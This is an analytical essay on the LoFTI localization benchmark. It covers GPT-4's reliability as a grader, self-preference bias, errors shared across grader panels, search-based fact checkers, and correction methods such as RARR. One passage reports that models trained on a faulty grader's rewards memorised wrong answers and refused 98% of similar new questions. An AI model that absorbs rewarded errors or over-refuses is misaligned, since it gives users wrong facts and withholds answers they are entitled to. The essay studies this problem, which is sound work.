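| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

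Simon and colleagues write that GPT-4 raised scores by 0.1 to 0.2 across all metrics and models. That range is about right for four systems' EC scores and for plain Mixtral's CQ score, but not for the other scores. Every system's FC score except plain Mixtral's is within two points of the human figure.

Similar averages don't mean that GPT-4 and the annotators agreed about individual passages. In the question-answering task, the annotators gave Mixtral an overall FC of 0.59 and GPT-4 gave it 0.61. These scores were close because larger differences mostly cancelled out. GPT-4's scores were 3 points lower than the annotators' for India, 5 points lower for states and 15 points higher for cities.

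Something similar may have happened with Llama's rewrites. GPT-4 accepted entities at a rate 13 points higher than people did, but its FC was the same as theirs, so it must have rejected more passages over their details. It may have rejected the passages whose entities it had wrongly accepted, or it may have rejected correct ones. The paper doesn't compare individual grades, so we can't tell which.

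Simon and colleagues also argue that GPT-4's grades are good enough for comparing systems. Those grades do put the systems in roughly the same order as human grades, and in exactly the same order for FC, but the gaps between systems differ. In EC, GPT-4 leads Llama by 15 points in the human grades and by 2 in its own, and in CQ its own grades put Llama first. Editing plain Mixtral's text with web evidence raised FC by 13 points in the human grades but by only 3 in GPT-4's. This difference matters more in practice, because a developer who relied on GPT-4's grades might well have abandoned a method that worked.

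One possible remedy is to measure the grader's errors on a sample that people have also graded, then correct its scores. If s and f are known, the first equation gives t = (G − f) ÷ (s − f). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such error rates and warns that estimates can be biased when a grader performs unevenly across the test set.

LoFTI shows how large that problem can be. Suppose a developer measured GPT-4's false-pass rate on Mixtral's city rewrites (0.31), assumed that GPT-4 passes every right entity, and used this to correct Llama's score of 0.78. The corrected EC would be 0.68, whereas the human figure was 0.50. The correction needs a separate human-graded sample for each system and each locality level, which removes much of the work saved by using GPT-4 as the grader.

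Grading single facts didn't solve the problem either. On 250 of Mixtral's rewrites, GPT-4 gave a FActScore of 0.70, while people gave 0.56. By the same calculation as before, GPT-4 passed at least 32% of the unsupported facts. The paper doesn't state whether GPT-4 could consult a source. If it couldn't, splitting a passage about The Mystic Moods into separate claims about its city, genre and album would only give it several claims it can't check instead of one passage.

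### Whether GPT-4 favours its own rewrites

Simon and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours its own output, because it graded its own entities about equally at every locality level (0.80, 0.80 and 0.84), while people graded them lower for cities (0.83, 0.83 and 0.75). But GPT-4's grades for Llama vary just as little between levels. Across all 250 items, GPT-4 also gave itself no higher an EC score than people did, while it scored the other systems 10 to 13 points higher than people did.

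*Self-preference* is hard to measure because a model's high grades for its own answers may be accurate. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting a trusted grade from the grade that a model gives its own answer. With LoFTI's human grades as the trusted ones, the difference for GPT-4 is 0 for EC, +0.01 for CQ and −0.01 for FC, so GPT-4 shows no self-preference by this measure.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison between the grader's own wrong answers and equally wrong answers from a model of similar ability. LoFTI's published averages don't allow this, and neither Mixtral nor Llama matched GPT-4's ability. The closest available comparison uses the lowest possible false-pass rates for cities. GPT-4 passed at least 36% of its own wrong entities, a minimum higher than that for plain Mixtral's wrong entities and lower than that for Llama's. These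 figures neither establish nor rule out a bias.

GPT-4's lack of knowledge explains the grades better than a preference for its own work does. A model that mistakes Khandra for Milkha Singh's hometown will make that error when rewriting a text and accept it when grading one. Simon and colleagues list among their limitations that GPT-4 is not good at identifying entities in small places or facts about them. This weakness would also explain why GPT-4 graded every system too generously at city level.

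Newer studies of self-preference disagree, partly because they measure different things. *UDA* (2025) compared how several models graded answers on one benchmark and found self-preference ranging from −38% to +90%, so some models marked themselves down. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model tested on medical answers ranked its own answers too high compared with where outside graders put them. The effect was largest in two GPT models. One of them, Terra, placed its own answer above 93.7% of competing answers, yet on a measure based on scores it showed the strongest bias *against* itself. (Terra's answers were also the second best overall, so it had earned part of that ranking.)

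Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge selections of story constraints from a shared pool. When the models didn't know who had made a selection, they showed no self-preference. When the researchers attached labels, even false ones, the models scored selections labelled as their own higher and those labelled as another model's lower. LoFTI's published grading prompts don't identify the model that wrote the rewrite, so this bias probably had little effect there.

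Using a different model to grade than to write is still sensible, because it takes no extra effort and the grader may have learned about a town that the writer hadn't. Even so, GPT-4 accepted most of Llama's wrong entities.

### Later models and planted errors

The LoFTI grades come from gpt-4-turbo, and there seems to be no comparable test of a 2026 model. ReFACT gives some evidence about newer models. Wang and colleagues took highly rated answers from a science forum on Reddit and had a language model plant an error in each, either by reversing a statement or by replacing a term, such as "your DNA" with "your RNA". People then kept only the 1,001 altered answers that were still coherent but false. These answers read well and are mostly true, like a rewrite with the wrong founding year.

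The graders had no sources. GPT-4o passed 34% of the altered answers, and GPT-4o-mini passed 59%. Llama 3.3 70B passed only 10%, but just 62% of the answers it flagged had been altered. If the set contained equal numbers of altered and original answers, Llama also rejected about 55% of the originals. A grader this strict would keep most errors out of a textbook, but it would also send more than half of the good passages back for checking.

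Showing the grader both versions didn't reliably help. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.60 when it had to pick the altered answer out of a pair, and Llama's fell to 0.50, which is chance. (Wang and colleagues conclude that comparison is harder than judging one answer alone. That is true of most of their models, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 improved from 0.65 to 0.71.)

The graders were also bad at locating the error. GPT-4o marked the right place for 47% of replaced terms and 66% of reversed statements. When the open-weight models marked the wrong words, about 61% of their choices were unrelated to the actual error. They often picked a prominent technical term instead. Such a grader may correctly fail a text but for the wrong reason, and an editor who follows its advice could change a correct date and leave the false one in place.

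Asking the grader to reason first made little difference or made things worse. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the largest Gemma model's score fell from 0.71 to 0.64, and Llama 3.3's stayed at about 0.65. Wang and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, which extra reasoning can't supply. The same should apply when a grader checks claims about a band in Delhi, although reasoning can sometimes reveal a contradiction, such as a founder who died before the founding date.

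ReFACT is an imperfect stand-in for localization because it covers science and its errors were planted by a model instructed to be convincing. Its labels also contain some noise. Three annotators checked the same 100 samples, and pairs of them agreed only about 73% of the time, so some of the graders' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

### Several graders with the same gaps

Taking a majority vote among several graders may not catch invented facts, because the graders are likely to make the same errors. Language models train on much of the same text, and a town with few web pages is obscure to all of them. If ten graders were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a wrong majority would be rare.

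Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten model graders made mistakes together. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.21, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Here n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation. Adding graders soon stops helping, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. With a correlation of 0.21, even a thousand graders would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

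Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if both are accurate overall, or if they share a developer or a basic design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of grading model. That study covered rubric grading, where some of the "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

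Answers can also be wrong when they all agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight answers to each medical question. On three benchmarks, all eight agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder benchmark, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers in the test. Retrieved evidence against the answer worked better, but it overturned only 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers, along with up to 5.5% of the correct ones.

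There is also evidence in favour of voting. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among models from different families to choose the best of several answers. This beat using a single model as the checker on all seven benchmarks, and did so again when a different model had written the answers. The benchmarks include competition mathematics and advanced science questions, where a model can often work out the answer and wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A model can't work out the launch date of a children's channel in the same way. The paper also finds that voting can't reduce errors below a certain level, because the whole panel shares some of them.

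For localization, a panel would probably help most with entities that some of the models have information about. Llama moved the heavy metal band Nicotine to Kolkata, for example, and one grader in five might identify it as a band from Indore. A simple majority vote would then override the only grader with the relevant fact. It would be better to look the band up whenever any grader raises a specific objection.

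False passes do more damage when a developer uses the grader to train a model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) reports 814 training experiments in which small models learned to answer questions from memory or abstain, with rewards from various graders. If a grader rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question. A model trained with a grader that accepts The Mystic Moods could memorise that answer in the same way. The grader's knowledge hardly carried over to new questions, but some of its mistakes did. One grader rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained with it refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind.

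### People without sources

A person who grades from memory faces the same difficulty as a model. Few people know whether a jazz-rock band recorded an album in Delhi in 1972. LoFTI's human grades are better than GPT-4's largely because the annotators had to look for evidence online. Someone who hadn't searched might well have passed many of the same passages.

People agree closely on what counts as a hallucination when they have the correct answers to check against. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators used verified answers and supporting evidence to mark hallucinations in the output of 17 models, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.94 and 0.98. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers reached 0.88 on legal answers without specialist training, because they had the official answer and the relevant documents. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*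 (2026) describes a similar procedure for 900 answers, in which annotators first compared each answer with a reference and consulted outside sources if the reference wasn't enough.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, write that reliable annotation becomes nearly impossible when people have little access to outside sources. They assumed this and didn't test it, since all 40 participants had either Google or GPT-4o with web search. Each participant corrected 15 Chinese answers written by language models in about an hour, or four minutes per answer. The tool made no significant difference to the time taken or the amount of text deleted.

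Even with these tools, people missed errors. One answer credited the director Andrei Konchalovsky with *Russian Ark*, a real film by Alexander Sokurov, and one of the four participants who corrected that answer left the false credit in. A real title attached to the wrong person resembles the misplaced entities in LoFTI and is easy to miss for the same reason.

The instructions also affected agreement. It was 0.756 for Liu and colleagues' corrections, compared with 0.462 in an earlier project whose annotators only highlighted errors in the same answers. A person has to find the right date to correct a wrong one, but needs only a suspicion to highlight it. However, the earlier annotators had used Wikipedia, so the difference in tools may explain part of the gap.

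Participants from outside computer science deleted about 25% more text than those with a computing background. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because most of the participants from outside computing had studied the humanities, and many of the questions were about history or art. More deletions don't necessarily mean more errors found, but the explanation is reasonable. It implies that a Delhi music critic would be a better judge of The Mystic Moods than an engineer.

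These studies don't measure how much worse people do without any sources. A direct test would give the same LoFTI rewrites to two groups of annotators, one with web access and one without, and count the invented bands and cartoonists that each group passed.

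## Checking and correcting a rewrite against outside sources

Someone has to look up whether a Delhi band called The Mystic Moods recorded an album in 1972. Programs can now do much of this work. In LoFTI, web evidence raised the share of Mixtral's passages that were fully correct from 35% to about 50%. But the best recent checkers still accept about a third of unsupported claims, and their usual procedure doesn't check whether an entity belongs to the target location.

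### Splitting the passage into claims

Most open-book checkers follow a pattern set by FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. FActScore splits a text into *atomic facts*, statements that each contain one piece of information, and compares each with a knowledge source. The score is the fraction of facts that the source supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out that FActScore's way of extracting facts suits only biographies.

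SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method to other subjects and to the open web. It splits the text into claims, replaces vague references such as "the band" with names, and drops claims that it judges irrelevant. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes the last step, in which SAFE runs up to five rounds of Google searches for each remaining claim and a language model judges whether the results support it, contradict it or are irrelevant to it. Critics of SAFE argue that the relevance step discards many claims that could be checked. A localized rewrite doesn't need that step, because nearly every detail in it is meant to match one in the reference text.

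Adapted to localized rewrites, the procedure is:

1. Split the passage into claims with one detail each, and leave out opinions such as "popular".
2. Write the entity's name and place into every claim. "The band formed in 2006" becomes "Cactus, a band from Kolkata, formed in 2006".
3. Search for evidence on each claim, with the place in the query. Simon and colleagues put the target location at the front of every search.
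4. Compare the claim with the pages found, and mark it as supported, contradicted or not found.
5. Fail the passage if any claim is contradicted, and deal separately with claims that were not found.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims before checking it helps most when the sentence is complicated. *CREDENCE* (2026) compared the same checker with and without splitting on five benchmarks. Splitting raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points where the claims were already simple and by 25.8 points on complex scientific claims. When a sentence makes three claims and the evidence strongly supports two of them, a checker that processes the whole sentence at once can miss that the evidence contradicts the third.

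However, in CREDENCE the verdict on a whole sentence follows the majority of its parts, so a passage with the right city, genre and singer but the wrong founding year would pass. An editor needs the stricter rule in step 5, which LoFTI's factual correctness (FC) also uses.

When a program splits a sentence into claims, the claims can change meaning or lose necessary context, as Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *ElementCheck*. LoFTI's annotators had the same problem with FActScore. *ElementCheck* keeps the full sentence available throughout. It checks simple sentences whole, breaks complex ones into linked pairs of entities, and searches again only for the pairs that remain uncertain. In a localized rewrite, keeping the sentence beside each claim adds very little text, since most passages are only a sentence or two long.

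### Cactus, claim by claim

In rewriting a passage for Kolkata, Mixtral replaced Avenged Sevenfold, a Californian heavy metal band, with Cactus, a real Kolkata band. The annotators accepted the substitution but rejected the details. A later version, written with web evidence, passed on every measure, so it can serve as the source here.

| Claim in Mixtral's first version | The accepted version | Verdict |
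|---|---|---|
| Cactus is a band from Kolkata | The same | Supported |
| It plays heavy metal | The same | Supported, but doubtful |
| It formed in 2006 | 1992 | Contradicted |
| Its vocalist is Bipul Das | Sidhartha Sankar "Sidhu" Ray and Abhijit "Pata" Barman | Contradicted |
| Its lead guitarist is Sidharth Roy | Boidurjyo Chowdhury and Samrat Banerjee on guitar | Contradicted |
| Its rhythm guitarist is Swarnendu Biswas | The same two guitarists | Contradicted |
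| Its drummer is Shayan Ghosh | Arnab Tabla Dasgupta | Contradicted |

The founding year of Cactus is easy to check, because a band has only one and any good page about the band will give it. The line-up is harder to check, because a checker can reject Bipul Das as a member only if it finds a complete and current list of members. An interview that mentions Sidhu wouldn't rule out a second vocalist, and an old list wouldn't show who plays in the band now. If the checker finds only pages like these, it should mark Das as "not found".

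Mixtral may have based the guitarist "Sidharth Roy" on the singer Sidhartha Ray, since Roy and Ray are two English spellings of the same Bengali surname. A checker that matches names loosely could find Ray on the band's page and count this as support for Roy.

Three of the wrong names, those of two guitarists and a drummer, were also unnecessary because the reference text names only Avenged Sevenfold's vocalist. GPT-4 chose another Kolkata band, Fossils, and named only its vocalist, Rupam Islam, in a passage that was fully correct. Before checking anything online, an editor can delete claims that have no match in the reference text.

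### How well the checkers work

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, compared six search-based checkers, including their own, with language models that judged claims from memory. The table gives results on long model-written answers whose claims people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't score well by marking every claim as supported. The number of searches is an average over this test set and another.

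| Checker | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | – | 70.7 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | – | 72.2 | 42% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer (8 billion parameters) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |

SAFE made over a hundred searches per text and still accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims. Without searching, Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher macro-F1 than any of the five older checkers, although VeriFastScore accepted fewer unsupported claims. Searching is not enough if the checker misjudges the results. Some of these differences may come from the language model inside each checker.

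The comparison is also less precise than the decimals suggest, because the checkers were partly graded on different claims. Zheng and colleagues scored a checker's verdict only when its claim closely matched the wording of a human-labelled claim, and EAVer's claims matched far more often than those of FActScore or FIRE.

A false-pass rate of 36% per claim matters most when a passage contains a single error, such as one wrong year, because the passage then gets through 36% of the time. If a passage had five false claims, as the Cactus text did, and the checker's verdicts were independent, all five would get through only about 0.6% of the time. Verdicts on four invented members of one band would hardly be independent, but a checker is still much more likely to flag a wholly invented line-up than one wrong date.

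EAVer reduces the number of searches by grouping claims about the same entity and reusing the evidence. Earlier checkers searched for each claim separately and found many of the same pages again. In an efficiency test, between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links they found were repeats. Grouping suits localized rewrites well, since one page about Cactus might be enough to check both its founding year and its line-up.

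The other saving is to judge a group of claims without searching when the model is highly confident about all of them. This is riskier for localization. GPT-4 placed Milkha Singh in Khandra without expressing doubt, and a checker that was confident in the same error could skip the search that would correct it. It would be safer to require at least one search for every entity, which would still cost far less than SAFE.

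### Whether the entity exists and belongs to the place

The claim "Cactus formed in 2006" can be true only if Cactus exists. Anyone checking a localized rewrite should first confirm that the entity is real, belongs to the right category and comes from the target location. If any of these is wrong, the rest of the passage is useless.

A database can do part of the checking. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had seven models write short texts in 13 languages about everyday life in 19 countries and regions, such as a person from China having dinner. They then searched Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, for the foods, books, songs and other things the texts mentioned. Each entry has its own identifier, so "Peking Duck" and its Chinese name lead to the same one.

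Their program has GPT-4o-mini pick out the entities in a text. It then searches Wikidata's labels and alternative names for each one, first in the language of the text and then in English. "Lemon" could be a fruit or a film, so the program follows the links from each candidate to broader categories and keeps a candidate that leads to the right one, such as food. Finally, it retrieves facts such as the country of origin. The same method could catch "Padmashri Rahul Aware", because the real Rahul Aware's entry should lead to wrestling, not comics.

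Checking rewrites for LoFTI's narrower locations requires location data more specific than the country. A gazetteer, which lists places with their coordinates and the areas that contain them, can link a village to its district, state and country. It would also show that there are two places called Khandra, so someone could ask the user which one they meant. If a database linked Nicotine to Indore, a program could reject Llama's description of the band as a "heavy metal band from Kolkata" before anyone checked its line-up.

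This check works best for buildings and waterfalls because they stay in one place. It is harder to apply to people. A database may list an actor's birthplace, but a user who asks for an actor from Thanjavur might also accept one who grew up or worked there. The checker needs a rule about which connections count.

In *MAKIEVAL*, between 26% (transport) and 36% (clothing) of the extracted entities had no match in Wikidata. Zhao and colleagues found clear signs of invention among these, including books, songs and dishes that don't exist, but didn't count how many were invented. Some entities must have gone unmatched for other reasons. In a manual check, 10% to 14% of what GPT-4o-mini extracted wasn't the kind of thing it was supposed to find, such as the utensils it sometimes listed under food. It also seems unlikely that models invent garments more often than book titles, so clothing probably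 had the highest unmatched share because Wikidata has no entry for an ordinary description of a coat.

Zhao and colleagues write that gaps and errors in Wikidata are rare and had little effect on their results. That may be true of popular books and national dishes, but a schoolteacher or singer in a small Indian town is much less likely to have an entry. A missing entry is therefore a reason to search further before rejecting a rewrite.

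### Comparing the rewrite with the reference text

A simple program can check for carry-overs without a web search by listing every date, number and name that appears in both texts. It can also list distinctive phrases that stayed the same, but this will produce more false alarms. The table applies this check to LoFTI passages from earlier sections.

| Rewrite | Dates and figures flagged | Phrases flagged | Result |
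|---|---|---|---|
| Derailment in Andhra Pradesh | 3 February 2023, 8:55 p.m., 38 | "hazardous materials" | Carry-overs found |
| Indian Institute of Science | None | "European research institution" | Carry-over found only by phrase |
| Jog Falls, height changed from 250 to 253 metres | None | None of importance | No false alarm |
| Cactus, first version | None | "heavy metal" | Genre needs a source |
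| The Mystic Moods | None | "album was recorded in" | Invention missed |

If a rewrite keeps a year from the original text, the year calls for a search. If it keeps the day, month and year, the date is almost certainly a mistake unless both passages describe the same event. Two companies founded at random within the same 50 years would share a founding year about once in 50 times, but the exact day only about once in 18,000.

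It is less clear whether "heavy metal" is correct. The annotators accepted it for Cactus, but another version of the passage, edited with web evidence, also calls the band one of the first professional *Bangla rock* bands. Mixtral may have kept the genre because Avenged Sevenfold plays heavy metal. A comparison can't show whether it did, but it can help an editor notice a phrase that is easy to overlook because it sounds right.

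The check finds only copied details. In the Mystic Moods passage, Mixtral changed both the recording date and the release date. It kept the one-year gap between them, but so did the approved passage about Indian Ocean, so the gap is not evidence of an error. No published test seems to measure how many of LoFTI's errors a comparison like this would catch. Such a test would take little work, since the benchmark contains all the reference texts.

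### When the search finds nothing

A search that turns up no trace of a claim has two possible explanations. The model may have invented it, or nobody may have written about it online. The balance between the two depends on the place. Suppose that a share *a* of the claims are true and that a search finds evidence for a true claim with probability *r*. If false claims always come back as "not found", then the share of "not found" claims that are actually true is

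a(1 − r) ÷ [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)]

If 80% of the claims in a rewrite are true, the share of true claims among those a search doesn't find depends on how well documented the place is. If the search finds 95% of the true claims about a well-documented city such as Mumbai, and none of the false ones, about 17% of the claims it doesn't find are true. If it finds only half of the true claims about a small town, the share is 67%. These search rates are only illustrations, but they show that claims not found can be mostly invented for a large city and mostly true but undocumented for a village. In practice, a search will also contradict some of the false claims, which raises the true share of the remainder.

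*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites earlier work in which a checker's verdicts changed depending on which fact source it was given. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), VeriScore covers more topics than earlier checkers partly because it uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. The only record of a school's opening date may be in a local newspaper or on the school's website, and a checker limited to Wikipedia would miss it.

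LoFTI fails any passage that contains an undocumented claim. This rule suits a textbook or an encyclopedia, because an editor can't responsibly print what nobody can confirm. It is a less fair measure of what models know, since it will tend to penalize true statements about small places more than true statements about India as a whole.

The penalty probably didn't distort GPT-4's results for cities much, since when GPT-4 had the right entity, it got the details right nearly as often for cities as for India as a whole. Mixtral's details were noticeably worse for cities, and some of that could be due to the penalty. The best solution would be to report contradicted and undocumented claims separately. An editor could then correct the contradicted claims, and either delete the undocumented ones or ask a local resident about them.

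Searches can also find the wrong thing. Looking up The Mystic Moods leads to the Mystic Moods Orchestra, an American group that recorded in the 1960s and 1970s. A careless checker could take this result as proof that the Delhi band existed. Cactus shares its name with an American hard rock band and a plant, so the query has to include the place.

Sources sometimes disagree, as they do about the height of Dudhsagar Falls. When *ElementCheck* can't resolve a conflict, it gives the sentence the same final label as one with too little evidence. That simplifies scoring, but an editor needs to know which problem the sentence has. If sources give two heights, the editor needs to choose one or write "about", but will probably have to cut a drummer whom no source mentions.

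Finally, a language model may have written the page used for checking. Anyone who looked up Weldborough Hot Springs online before the error came to light could have found a tour company's website recommending them. One of Simon and colleagues' prompts shows a similar risk. Mixtral had written that the Bengali actor Prosenjit Chatterjee had early acclaim, then personal challenges, then a resurgence in popularity and commercial success, a story that fits the reference text about Robert Downey Jr. One of the three pieces of "evidence" in the prompt contains the same sequence in nearly the same words, combined with details from another piece. A language model may well have written it from the draft it is supposed to support. Simon and colleagues don't explain where it came from.

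### Editing the text or writing it again

Simon and colleagues tried two methods for correcting the errors a checker finds. Both used Mixtral as the writer and Microsoft's Bing as the search engine.

The first method, RARR (Gao and colleagues, 2023), edits a finished text. A model turns the text into questions, such as which city a monument is in, and searches for evidence on each one. It then checks whether the evidence agrees with the text, disagrees with it or is irrelevant. If the evidence disagrees, the model is prompted to correct the text using that evidence. The original method makes a separate edit for each question. Simon and colleagues combined these edits into one because repeated edits made the text longer and spoiled its style.

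The second method, called Mixtral Revised, begins with the same questions and searches. It filters the evidence, and Mixtral then writes the passage again from the reference text, the target location and the filtered evidence. The new prompt leaves out the first draft and specifies about the same word count as the reference text.

The table gives human grades for the 250-item subset. The FC ÷ EC column is again the share of passages with the right entity that also have every detail right.

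| System | EC | FC | FC ÷ EC | FC, India | FC, state | FC, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Mixtral with RARR | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Mixtral Revised | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4, no search | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Web evidence mainly improved the details. Of Mixtral Revised's 16-point gain in FC, about 12 points came from better details and 4 from better entities. When it chose a suitable entity, Mixtral Revised got every detail right about as often as GPT-4 did without web evidence. Mixtral Revised remained well behind GPT-4 overall because it chose a suitable entity less often.

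The averages hide some damage. Simon and colleagues don't report how many correct passages became wrong, but their significance tests allow a reconstruction. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in score by size. With scores of only 0 and 1, all changes are the same size, so the test statistic is

W = k(n + 1) ÷ 2

where n is the number of passages whose score changed and k is the number that changed in the less common direction. For RARR's FC, W is 528. The only whole numbers that also fit the 13-point rise are n = 65 and k = 16. For Mixtral Revised, W is 341, which gives n = 61 and k = 11.

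| System | Wrong passages put right | Correct passages spoiled | Correct passages out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | – | – | 88 |
| Mixtral with RARR | 49 | 16 | 121 |
| Mixtral Revised | 50 | 11 | 127 |

RARR and Mixtral Revised each corrected about three in ten of the wrong passages. RARR also introduced errors into nearly one in five of the correct passages, and Mixtral Revised into one in eight. The difference between the two methods is six passages out of 250, which could easily be chance. A simple improvement to either would be to leave a passage unchanged when every claim in it already has support.

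The Cactus text shows two weaknesses of editing. RARR corrected the founding year to 1992 but left all four wrong musicians in place. It also added the band's influences, among them Deep Purple and Pink Floyd, and the date and venue of its first professional concert. The reference text has nothing like this, and the editing prompt had told the model not to add information. The passage still failed on FC. Mixtral Revised replaced the line-up and passed. (An appendix to the paper presents a different RARR output for the same text, with the line-up corrected. The graded version is the one with the wrong musicians.)

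The paper doesn't explain why the musicians' names stayed in the text, but a possible reason is that RARR edits a claim only when it finds evidence that contradicts it. Pages about Cactus will give a founding year other than 2006, but no page is likely to state that Bipul Das is not its vocalist. If the search doesn't return a full list of members, the evidence counts as irrelevant and the name stays. An editing method for localized text should also remove or replace unsupported claims.

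A passage written from evidence can still include details that the evidence doesn't contain. The Mixtral Revised prompt includes a worked example about Tata Motors. The explanation for the passage attributes the company's Mumbai headquarters to the evidence, but neither piece of evidence mentions Mumbai. The detail is true, but the example still teaches the model to present something from memory as if it had a source. The evidence also gives no day or month for the company's incorporation, so the passage gives only "1945", which is less exact than the Ford passage but better than a guess.

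### Replacing one answer at a time

ModQGA, the system that Balepur and colleagues built for text fact transfer, changes as little of the original as possible. It treats every detail that needs replacing as the answer to a question, and works in four steps:

1. A model reads the source text and produces pairs of questions and answers. "Communist Party" answers "What is Joseph Stalin's party?"
2. The program puts the new topic into the question, which becomes "What is Nelson Mandela's party?"
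3. It retrieves relevant sentences from a collection of facts about the new topic, and a second model selects a phrase from them as the answer.
4. It puts the new answer, "ANC", in place of the old one and leaves the remaining words alone.

The second model also receives the old answer, which guides it to a reply of the same kind. If the source text calls a university "rural", "suburban" is a better answer to "Where is Stanford located?" than "California", although both are correct. To train the model to do this, Balepur and colleagues replaced words in known answers with similar words and used the results as hints. They also found that leaving the topic's name out of a question sometimes retrieved better evidence, because the name brought up sentences that mentioned the topic but didn't answer the question.

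ModQGA was compared with GPT-3.5, which was run once from memory and once with five retrieved facts. None of the systems was given examples of the task. Each score is the share of output sentences that a small trained model judged to follow from the correct text.

| Test set | ModQGA | GPT-3.5 from memory | GPT-3.5 with retrieved facts | Source text copied unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US colleges | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
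| Medicine | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Biographical facts | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Facts on any subject | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Retrieved facts improved GPT-3.5's score on colleges but lowered it on medicine and general facts, where its outputs grew to 2.6 and 3.2 times the length of the correct text. GPT-3.5 may have included evidence that had no place in the original, as RARR did with Cactus. Selecting one answer for each slot prevents this.

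Two students also compared 50 outputs from the college and biographical sets. For colleges, they judged ModQGA more factual than GPT-3.5 with retrieval in 47% of cases and less factual in 4%. For biographical facts, the difference was small, at 13% and 9%. They preferred ModQGA's style in both sets.

ModQGA's typical error in a localized rewrite would probably be carry-over, where a detail specific to the original location stays in the text. This happens if the first model fails to produce a question about that detail. One of the paper's measures of hallucination can't detect this error because it counts only words that appear in neither the source text nor the collection of facts, so an unchanged copy of the source text gets a perfect score.

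Unlike a LoFTI model, the system also received the name of the new topic and a collection of facts that Balepur and colleagues assumed to be free of errors and contradictions. It keeps the best available answer to each question and has no step for leaving a slot empty. The method would still suit localization well if another program first found the counterpart, gathered reliable pages about it, and rejected weak answers.

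### Finding the counterpart first

Both of Simon and colleagues' methods searched the web after Mixtral had chosen an entity. For the jazz-rock item, that means searching for The Mystic Moods, when searching for jazz-rock bands from Delhi would have been more useful. Every later question about albums and dates depends on that first choice. The editing prompt even instructed the model to keep the text's main entity.

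In 100 city rewrites, Mixtral Revised chose the wrong entity in 48, chose the right entity but got a detail wrong in 18, and made no error in 34. If it had always started with a suitable entity and got the details right as often as it did in the 52 rewrites with the right entity, about 65 would have been correct. That estimate is optimistic, since information about the entities Mixtral missed is probably harder to find. Even so, most of the possible improvement would come from choosing the right entity.

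It would be better to search for candidates in the target location, confirm that one exists and fits the category, and collect pages about it before writing. The model would also not have to recall a name from a place and a role, which models seem to do badly. If a page about athletes from Khandra mentions Neeraj Chopra, the model can read his name there. A program could also compare how well several candidates are documented and choose one whose sources cover every slot in the reference text.

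Simon and colleagues are less hopeful about outside sources in general. They argue that a model that misunderstands what an entity is can misread even accurate evidence about it. They also report that their searches didn't always find the right evidence. Both problems would remain if the search came before the rewrite, because a model could still choose the wrong Khandra or mistake an advertisement for a reliable source.

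No published study appears to have tested how well a 2026 model with web search localizes factual passages, checking every detail by hand. Evidence from related tasks suggests that current models would still make mistakes. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public ranking, dated 22 October 2026, of how well models summarize a document they are given. The latest models from four big developers, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, even though the task required no searching.

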